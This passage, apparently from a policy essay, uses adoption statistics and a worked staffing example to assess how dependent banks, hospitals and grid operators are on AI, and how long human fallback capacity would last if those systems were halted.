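| Generative AI made up 56% of British financial firms' systems in 2026; foundation models made up 17% of uses in 2024 | Only 2% of the firms that answered in full gave agents broad autonomy |
| Third parties supplied 53% of highly material systems, up from 35% | Firms rated 7% of all systems highly material, down from 16% |
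| Generative AI inside American hospitals' record systems went from 32% to 61% in a year | In one trial, doctors turned their AI scribes on in about 30% of visits |
| California's grid operator took its outage agents from a pilot to daily use in about a year | Large American grid operators describe no frontier model that controls equipment |

The left-hand column mostly shows how many organisations have the technology. The right-hand column is closer to showing how much they let it do, so it is better evidence of the disruption a halt would cause. On these figures, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the control of grids and payments in 2026. Their argument is weaker for the first four rows of the table of integrations, where AI supports critical work and fewer safety rules apply.

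Slow change can also be enough to do damage. Suppose a bank's analysts could clear all 1,000 of its daily alerts without AI. The bank then lets a tenth of them leave each year without replacing them, because the AI makes up the difference. With a one-day limit on delays, the capacity formula shows how long the remaining staff could manage in a shutdown:

| Years without replacing staff | Alerts they can clear unaided each day | How long the fallback lasts |
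|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | Indefinitely |
| 1 | 900 | 9 days |
| 2 | 810 | About 4 days |
| 3 | 729 | Just under 3 days |

Most of the protection disappears in the first year. Barnett sees no clear point of no return for the economy as a whole, but a single integration crosses a threshold when the staff can no longer handle a normal day's work without the AI. The bank can go back by hiring if people with the right skills are still available.

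None of the surveys records when operators cross that threshold. An authority could find out by asking the same operators each year what share of a normal day's cases their staff could finish unaided. A fall from 100% to 90% would be a more urgent warning than a fall from 60% to 50%, because at 60% the fallback would already fail within two days.
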